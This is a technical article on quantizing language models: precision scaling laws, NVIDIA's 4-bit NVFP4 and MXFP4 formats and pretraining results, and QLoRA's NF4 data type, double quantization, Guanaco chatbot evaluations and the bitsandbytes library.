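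Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the same weights, so an error of the same size destroys more of it. They offer this as an intuition, but the pattern it is meant to explain also appeared with two other quantization methods. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) reports that a separate study by Ouyang and colleagues also found that fully trained models suffer more at low precision than undertrained ones.

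The formula also makes the result less alarming, because the number of bits needed to keep the damage constant grows only with the logarithm of the amount of training data. Each tenfold increase in data requires the same small increase in bits.

A second formula covers training in low precision from the start. It treats lost precision as lost parameters:

*N*_eff = *N* × (1 − e^(−*P*/γ))³

The cube is there because the weights, the activations and the stored attention values each contribute one factor. Kumar and colleagues assume that the cost of training is proportional to *N* × *D* × *P*, so halving the bits pays for twice the parameters. Their best precision comes out at 7 to 8 bits, whatever the budget. Setting γ to 4 gives this optimum and shows where it comes from:

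| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Parameters for the same cost | Effective size for the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 2 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 5.3 | 0.78 |

By this formula, 4-bit training is hardly better than 16-bit training, and 3-bit training is worse. The exact numbers are uncertain because Kumar and colleagues fitted the formula to small models with evenly spaced quantization levels and quantized only the forward pass. They checked it on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and called their trends "suggestive rather than prescriptive". *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), a study of training with very few bits per weight, also uses an effective parameter count but fits its own curve.

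Dettmers, whom Kumar thanks for comments on the work, took it as strong evidence that quantization was near its limit, and dismissed 4-bit training. His conclusions go further than the formulas support. In the formulas, quantizing after training does more damage the more data the model was trained on, but training with fewer bits adds the same loss regardless of the amount of data. The 4-bit result also depends on γ, which a better number format could change.

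### Four-bit formats in Blackwell chips

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can multiply 4-bit numbers directly. Dettmers has written that all the findings of the k-bit study ended up in this hardware. The chips support two 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, which both use the floating-point values introduced earlier (0, 0.5 and so on up to 6). NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes both formats in detail.

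| | Best in the k-bit study | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block size | 64 to 128 | 32 | 16 |
| Scaling constant per block | 16 bits | 8 bits, powers of two only | 8-bit floating point |
| Extra bits per weight | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Data type | Quantile or floating point | Floating point | Floating point |
| Activations | 16 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |

MXFP4 is close to block floating point, a much older technique where a group of numbers shares one exponent. In the classic version, each number keeps only its sign and digits, so the levels within a group are evenly spaced. MXFP4 adds a small exponent for each number. NVFP4 also allows the group's shared scale to be something other than a power of two, and adds one 32-bit scaling constant for the whole tensor.

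Suppose the largest value in a block is 7.2. The ideal scaling constant is 1.2, which brings 7.2 down to 6. MXFP4 has to round the constant up to 2, so 7.2 becomes 3.6, rounds to 4 and is restored as 8. NVFP4 can use 1.25, which restores 7.2 as 7.5. The smallest positive value the block can hold also falls from 1 to 0.625, so fewer small numbers round to zero.

Dettmers's claim is partly right. The k-bit study favoured 4 bits, small blocks and floating point. Floating point with two exponent bits, which Blackwell uses, did well at every bit width. But the chips leave out quantile quantization, the study's best data type, which needs a lookup table that is hard to build into fast hardware. The study also never tested 4-bit activations, on which Blackwell's speed depends. There is little sign that the study directly influenced the chips. NVIDIA's report builds on a 2023 industry standard for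 block formats and cites *LLM.int8()* on outliers, but does not cite the k-bit study.

### Pretraining in 4 bits

In the same report, NVIDIA's researchers tested 4-bit training at a far larger scale than Kumar and colleagues had. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, more than 800 per parameter, and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model was slightly better at mathematics and almost three points worse at coding.

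To achieve this, the researchers kept attention, the embeddings and about 16% of the linear layers, mostly those near the end of the network, in 16 bits, and the optimizer states in 32 bits. They also used rotations to spread out outliers in one of the two backward multiplications, and stochastic rounding for the gradients. Stochastic rounding turns 3.2 into 3 four times out of five and into 4 the rest of the time, so the average is still 3.2. Ordinary rounding would always give 3, and such errors add up over many steps.

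The format matters as well as the number of bits. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, MXFP4 needed 36% more training tokens than NVFP4 to reach the same loss. A formula that depends only on the number of bits cannot capture this difference.

NVIDIA has since used NVFP4 for much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

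| Model trained in NVFP4 | Tokens | Increase in loss | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B | 10 trillion | About 1.5% | 8-bit training |
| 8B, improved method | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% | 16-bit training |
| 30B, improved method | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% | 16-bit training |
| 550B | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% on average | Short 16-bit continuations |

The last figure is the least direct because a full 16-bit run of that size would have been very expensive. The team instead switched copies of the model to 16 bits after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. The initial gaps were 0.27, 0.28 and 0.25%, with no sign that more data made 4-bit training worse. But the copies started from weights trained in 4 bits, and 74 billion tokens may not undo all the effects of that. Training later became unstable, and switching to 16 bits did not fix it, which suggests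 a cause other than precision.

The figures for the improved method come from *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), in which Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined the best parts of several earlier methods. They also tried quantizing every linear layer, but the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens. Weaker methods often looked better than stronger ones early in training, and the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens. The runs behind Kumar and colleagues' formulas stopped at 26 billion tokens, too early to show how well a good method works or how a bad one fails.

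Dettmers was therefore wrong to dismiss 4-bit training, at least when a minority of sensitive layers keeps more bits. Finished models also perform well at 4 bits. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares a 16-bit model with its 4-bit release on ten agentic, coding and reasoning benchmarks. The 4-bit version scored 0.1 points lower on average, and its results on individual benchmarks ranged from 2.4 points worse to 1.9 points better.

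On NVIDIA's GB300 chips, 4-bit NVFP4 arithmetic has a peak speed three times that of 8-bit arithmetic and six times that of 16-bit. Kumar and colleagues had assumed that 4-bit arithmetic would be four times as fast as 16-bit; at six times the speed, their formula would favour 4 bits over 8. Actual training speeds up much less. Thinking Machines Lab's *End-to-End 4-Bit Training* (November 2026) used NVFP4 for the forward pass through the expert layers, which hold most of a large model's weights, and 8 bits for the backward pass, which is more sensitive to consistent rounding errors. Pretraining ran 8% faster than with 8 bits throughout, and reinforcement learning ran 20% faster.

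### Why Dettmers left the field

Small gains like these fit the reason Dettmers gives for dropping his earlier work in August 2024 and turning to coding agents, programs that find and fix faults in software. He writes that quantization and other efficiency research were "hitting diminishing returns" and had become less exciting, and that he did not expect chatbots to raise productivity enough. *Scaling Laws for Precision* appeared three months after the switch and confirmed a view he already held. The switch had drawbacks, since colleagues at the Allen Institute had hoped he would help with efficient training, and he published nothing for about a year.

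In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Dettmers argued that lower precision is a gain chip makers can have only once, as part of a broader argument about the limits of hardware. Going from 4 bits to 1 takes only two more halvings. Blackwell gives this some support, since the advantage of 4-bit over 16-bit arithmetic grew from four times to six between the GB200 and GB300 chips, while that of 8-bit arithmetic stayed at two. The computer scientist Dan Fu replied that existing chips are underused, so AI can progress without better ones. The rapid progress of AI in 2026 counts against any forecast that it was about to stall, and is consistent with Fu's view. It does not refute the claim about hardware, because better training methods, more chips and fuller use of each chip can all improve AI even if new chips no longer do the same work more cheaply. That claim could be tested by comparing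 the cost of a calculation at a fixed precision from one generation of chips to the next.

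## QLoRA and wider access to large models

Quantization reduces the memory needed to run a finished model, but finetuning the model for a new task takes far more. Finetuning continues training on a smaller set of examples and ordinarily changes every weight. Each parameter then needs 12 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 8 for the Adam optimizer's two states. For LLaMA-65B, that comes to 780 gigabytes, more than sixteen 48-gigabyte GPUs can hold.

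In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) finetuned the same model on one such card. The next table shows the bits needed per parameter, taken from Dettmers and colleagues' conference slides.

| | Full finetuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Adapter weights | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gradients | 16 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Optimizer states | 64 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total bits per parameter | 96 | 17.6 | 5.6 |
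| Total for 65 billion parameters | 780 GB | 143 GB | 45.5 GB |

(The slides give QLoRA's total as 5.2 bits, but the parts add up to 5.6, which is also closer to the 45.0 gigabytes the paper lists for this model.)

Most of the memory saving comes from LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. Quantization removes another 97 gigabytes, which reduces the number of cards needed from three to one.

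### Training through a frozen 4-bit model

LoRA leaves a layer's weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices, together called an adapter:

*Y* = *XW* + *sXL*₁*L*₂

Here *X* is the layer's input, *Y* its output and *s* a constant. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 64 has one matrix of 4,096 by 64 and another of 64 by 4,096, which together contain about 524,000 weights, or 3% as many as *W*. One of the adapter's matrices starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first.

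QLoRA stores *W* in 4 bits and the adapters in 16. Whenever a layer needs *W*, the GPU converts it to 16 bits and multiplies in 16 bits, so the method saves memory but not arithmetic. The GPU converts *W* again during the backward pass, because gradients have to go through *W* to reach the adapters in earlier layers. QLoRA computes no gradient for *W* and never updates it. A 4-bit weight could not record most updates, because a small change would round back to the same level. The 16-bit adapters can accumulate small changes, including ones that compensate for rounding errors in *W*.

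The adapters take up little memory. In a 7-billion-parameter model, small adapters use 26 megabytes, compared with 5,048 for the 4-bit weights. The gradients passing through the adapters' inputs need 567 megabytes for each training sequence, but gradient checkpointing reduces this to 18 by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. Dettmers and colleagues could therefore put an adapter on every linear layer without adding much memory. This mattered because adapters on the attention layers alone did not match full finetuning.

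### How NF4 gets its 16 values

The k-bit study had found that quantile quantization, which gives each level an equal share of the weights, was the best 4-bit data type. But finding the right levels for every tensor is slow. NF4 avoids this by assuming that trained weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so the same fixed table of levels can be used for every tensor. Dettmers and colleagues tested this assumption on the weights of LLaMA-7B. About 7.5% of the neurons failed the normality test, compared with the 5% that would fail by chance.

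Yoshida (2023), in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)*, sets out how the code builds the table:

1. Take 8 evenly spaced probabilities from 0.0323 to 0.5, and 9 from 0.5 to 0.9677.
2. For each probability, find the point on the standard normal distribution with that share of values below it. For 0.5 this point is 0, and for 0.9677 it is 1.848.
3. Remove one of the two zeros, which leaves 16 points.
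4. Divide them all by 1.848, so that they run from -1 to 1.

For example, the second-highest probability is 0.9092. Its point is 1.336, and dividing by 1.848 gives 0.723. The full table, rounded, is:

-1, -0.696, -0.525, -0.395, -0.284, -0.185, -0.091, 0, 0.080, 0.161, 0.246, 0.338, 0.441, 0.563, 0.723, 1

The values are closest together near zero, where most weights lie. With this table, the four numbers from the first example (0.12, -0.48, 0.31 and 0.70) come back as 0.113, -0.487, 0.309 and 0.70. In tests on models with up to 13 billion parameters, the average perplexity was 27.41 with NF4, 29.48 and 31.07 with two kinds of 4-bit floating point, and 34.34 with evenly spaced levels.

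The paper also calls NF4 "information theoretically optimal" for normally distributed weights, because each of its 16 values should be used equally often. Yoshida shows that this is wrong. Larger blocks tend to contain more extreme weights, so dividing a block by its largest weight pushes the others closer to zero. In a block of 4,096 weights, the largest is typically 3.76 standard deviations from zero, and under 1% of the others round to the top two values. The best set of 16 values therefore depends on the block size. Even with QLoRA's blocks of 64, the share of weights assigned to each value ranged from about 2% to 9%, whereas equal use would give 6.25%.

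Tables built to achieve equal use performed badly, so equal use was also a poor goal. Yoshida then designed tables that minimize the average rounding error. They beat NF4 in 8 of 10 language-modelling comparisons with blocks of 4,096, but in only 6 with blocks of 64, mostly by small margins. NF4 is therefore not optimal in theory, but it is hard to beat at the block size QLoRA uses. Yoshida stresses that the objection does not affect QLoRA's measured results.

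### Double quantization and paged optimizers

Small blocks need many scaling constants. One 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight. Double quantization quantizes these constants too. It subtracts their mean, because they are all positive, and stores each in 8 bits, with one 32-bit constant for every 256 of them. The cost per weight is then

8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.125 + 0.002 = 0.127 bits

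This saves 0.373 bits per weight, or about 3 gigabytes for a 65-billion-parameter model, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

Paged optimizers handle brief peaks in memory use, which occur when a batch contains a long sequence. When the GPU runs out of memory, NVIDIA's software moves optimizer states to the computer's main memory and brings them back for the next update. The 33-billion-parameter LLaMA takes up 24.7 gigabytes, so it needs paging to train on a 24-gigabyte consumer card. Paging did not slow training for the 65-billion-parameter model with batches of 16, but Dettmers and colleagues did not measure when it would.

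### Comparison with 16-bit finetuning

Dettmers and colleagues write in the abstract that QLoRA preserves "full 16-bit finetuning task performance". They tested this directly on models of up to 3 billion parameters, and QLoRA matched full finetuning. At 11 billion parameters, QLoRA scored 60.9 on an instruction-following test, compared with 62.0 for full finetuning, but the team did not replicate the 62.0 figure.

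Full finetuning of the LLaMA models was too expensive, so the team compared QLoRA with 16-bit LoRA. The next table shows average accuracy across four model sizes and two training datasets on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Storage of the frozen model | Average MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 53.0% |
| 4-bit floating point | 52.2% |
| NF4 with double quantization | 53.1% |

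This is good evidence that storing the frozen model in 4 bits does little harm. It does not show that adapters match full finetuning in large models, and the team wrote in the paper's limitations section that they had not established this at 33 or 65 billion parameters.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA adapters with full finetuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. On small and medium-sized datasets for instruction following and reasoning, LoRA learned as much from each example as full finetuning and reached the same final loss. This required adapters on all layers, especially the feed-forward ones, and a learning rate about ten times higher than for full finetuning. The finding on layers largely agrees with QLoRA's, though Thinking Machines Lab found no added benefit from adapters on attention layers.

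LoRA fell behind full finetuning when the dataset contained more information than the adapter could store. In some settings, large batches also hurt LoRA more than full finetuning, and raising the rank did not help. But in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a reward for each attempt, even rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information the rewards carry. With 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, right-or-wrong rewards supply at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters.

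Together, the two studies suggest that QLoRA can match full finetuning for most adaptations of pretrained models. They do not support using it for pretraining or for teaching a model large amounts of new material.

### The Guanaco chatbot

Dettmers and colleagues demonstrated QLoRA by finetuning LLaMA into a family of chatbots called Guanaco. They used 9,846 conversations from OASST1, a dataset written by volunteers. Finetuning the largest model took 24 hours on one professional GPU. GPT-4 scored that model's answers to the 80 questions in the Vicuna benchmark, and the total was 99.3% of ChatGPT's (the GPT-3.5 version).

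The margin of error was 4.4 percentage points, and the result also depended on the order in which GPT-4 saw the answers. Guanaco scored 96.7% in one order and 101.9% in the other. Dettmers and colleagues therefore recommended having a judge pick the better of two answers and using the results to give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. A model with a 100-point lead would be expected to win about 64% of the time.

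| Model | Human judges, 80 questions | GPT-4 as judge, 80 questions | GPT-4 as judge, 953 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1348 | 1294 |
| Guanaco 65B | 1023 | 1022 | 1008 |
| Guanaco 7B | 1010 | 879 | 860 |
| ChatGPT | 916 | 966 | 1015 |

The human judges rated the smallest Guanaco almost as highly as the largest, while GPT-4 gave them very different ratings. GPT-4 also rated its own answers much higher than people did. On the larger set of questions, ChatGPT scored slightly higher than Guanaco. The paper concludes that current chatbot benchmarks are "not trustworthy" for measuring performance accurately.

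Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues give a further reason for doubt in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They finetuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the finetuned models did little or no better than the originals. They had learned to write confident, well-organized answers that were often wrong, and the raters missed many of the errors. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers did not help, but starting from a larger model did.

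Guanaco was not an imitation model in this sense, because the rules for OASST1 forbade using GPT models. But its high ratings came from similar judges, and its test results show a similar pattern. The 65-billion-parameter model scored 63.4% on MMLU before finetuning and 62.2% after. It also had trouble with simple arithmetic. When prompted to factorize 1833, it output that the number was prime and then gave factors that multiply to 306. The paper's correction is also wrong, since 1833 is 3 × 13 × 47. Guanaco shows that a day of finetuning can turn a raw language model into a pleasant chatbot, but not that QLoRA closed the gap in ability.

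### bitsandbytes and other tools

Dettmers's methods reached most users through bitsandbytes and Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. Hugging Face announced support for LLM.int8() in *A Gentle Introduction to 8-bit Matrix Multiplication for transformers at scale* (2022). At the time, running BLOOM took eight 80-gigabyte GPUs costing about $15,000 each. In May 2023, Hugging Face added support for 4-bit models and QLoRA, announced in *Making LLMs even more accessible with bitsandbytes, 4-bit quantization and QLoRA*. UW NLP, the University of Washington group behind QLoRA, reported on its *QLoRA* code page that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Guanaco models could run on free online GPUs.

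By early December 2026, *bitsandbytes* had been downloaded 144.7 million times, including 3.6 million in the previous 30 days, according to pepy.tech. Earlier in the year, the site had shown 5.8 million downloads in 30 days. The counts include downloads by automated systems, which may fetch the library again for every software test, so they indicate heavy use but not the number of users. The library now also runs on AMD, Intel and Apple hardware, according to its PyPI page, and Hugging Face sponsors its maintenance.

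Other tools deserve much of the credit for reducing the computing resources needed to run models. The quantization method GPTQ predates QLoRA. Another method, AWQ, protects the weights that matter most to the output by rescaling them before rounding. The program llama.cpp runs quantized models on ordinary computers, even without a graphics card. Dettmers and colleagues acknowledge that people had already run 7-billion-parameter models on phones. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), the search terms used to find quantized models on Hugging Face included "4bit", "gptq" and "gguf", the file format of llama.cpp.

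The advantage of bitsandbytes over GPTQ is convenience. According to Hugging Face's *Integrations* guide, bitsandbytes can quantize a model while loading it, whereas GPTQ first has to process sample text. QLoRA's more distinctive contribution was to greatly reduce the memory needed for finetuning.

Petals, which Dettmers developed with Alexander Borzunov, Max Ryabinin and others, instead splits a model that is too large for one computer across volunteers' machines. Each machine holds some of the model's layers and sends its activations to the next machine over the internet. Petals stores weights in 8 bits so that each machine can hold more layers, and compresses the activations before sending them, as Dettmers had done between GPUs in 2016. The drawbacks are network delays and the need to trust strangers' computers with the data.

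### What one graphics card can do

A 32-billion-parameter model stored in NF4, at 4.127 bits per weight, takes up 16.5 gigabytes, so it fits on a 24-gigabyte consumer card with room for the text it is processing. NF4 models generated text for a single user 2.9 to 4 times as fast as 16-bit ones on NVIDIA's RTX 3090 and 4090 cards, but only 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast on some other GPUs.

Newer software can even train every weight on such cards. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) does this with 8-bit arithmetic and moves whatever does not fit on the card to the computer's main memory.

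| Task | Largest model shown | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| QLoRA finetuning | 33B | One 24 GB card |
| QLoRA finetuning | 65B | One 48 GB card |
| Training all weights, LLMQ | 7B | One 16 GB card |
| Training all weights, LLMQ | 14B | One RTX 4090 (24 GB) |
| Training all weights, LLMQ | 32B | Four RTX 4090s |

Even when a model fits on one graphics card, pretraining it there can take a year or more. On one RTX 4090, LLMQ trains a 7-billion-parameter model at 4,300 tokens per second. At that speed, finetuning on 100 million tokens would take about six and a half hours. Pretraining would take just over a year on 20 tokens per parameter and about 103 years on 2,000 per parameter, which is close to what Meta used for Llama-3-8B. Schultheis and Alistarh say that training a strong general model remains out of reach for all but large companies.

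The largest models also still do not fit on a single card. A model with a trillion parameters, a size that leading models now exceed, would need about 516 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits, or twenty-two 24-gigabyte cards. People with modest hardware therefore still depend on companies to pretrain models and release the weights. According to QLoRA's code page, the work would not have been possible without Meta's LLaMA.

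Dettmers has since looked for savings in the training data. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, produced a 32-billion-parameter coding agent for about $2,000 by finetuning on synthetic examples that need no software tests.

### Benefits and misuse

Dettmers and colleagues expected QLoRA to narrow the gap between large companies and small teams. They also expected it to help privacy, because people could adapt models without sending their data to a provider. They estimated that a phone could finetune a model on 3 million tokens overnight while charging. However, they also estimated, in the paper's appendix, that a person running a model alone uses more than 50 times as much energy per token as a company serving many users at once.

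Dettmers and his coauthors acknowledged that people could use finetuning to cause harm, but argued that wide access allows more independent scrutiny than leaving the technology to companies that release neither models nor code. Cheap finetuning also lowers the cost of weakening the safety training of any model whose weights are public. The paper did not test for this. Its only safety evaluation measured social bias, on which Guanaco 65B scored 43.5 and the original LLaMA 66.6, where lower is better. The researchers cautioned that Guanaco might not do as well on other kinds of bias.
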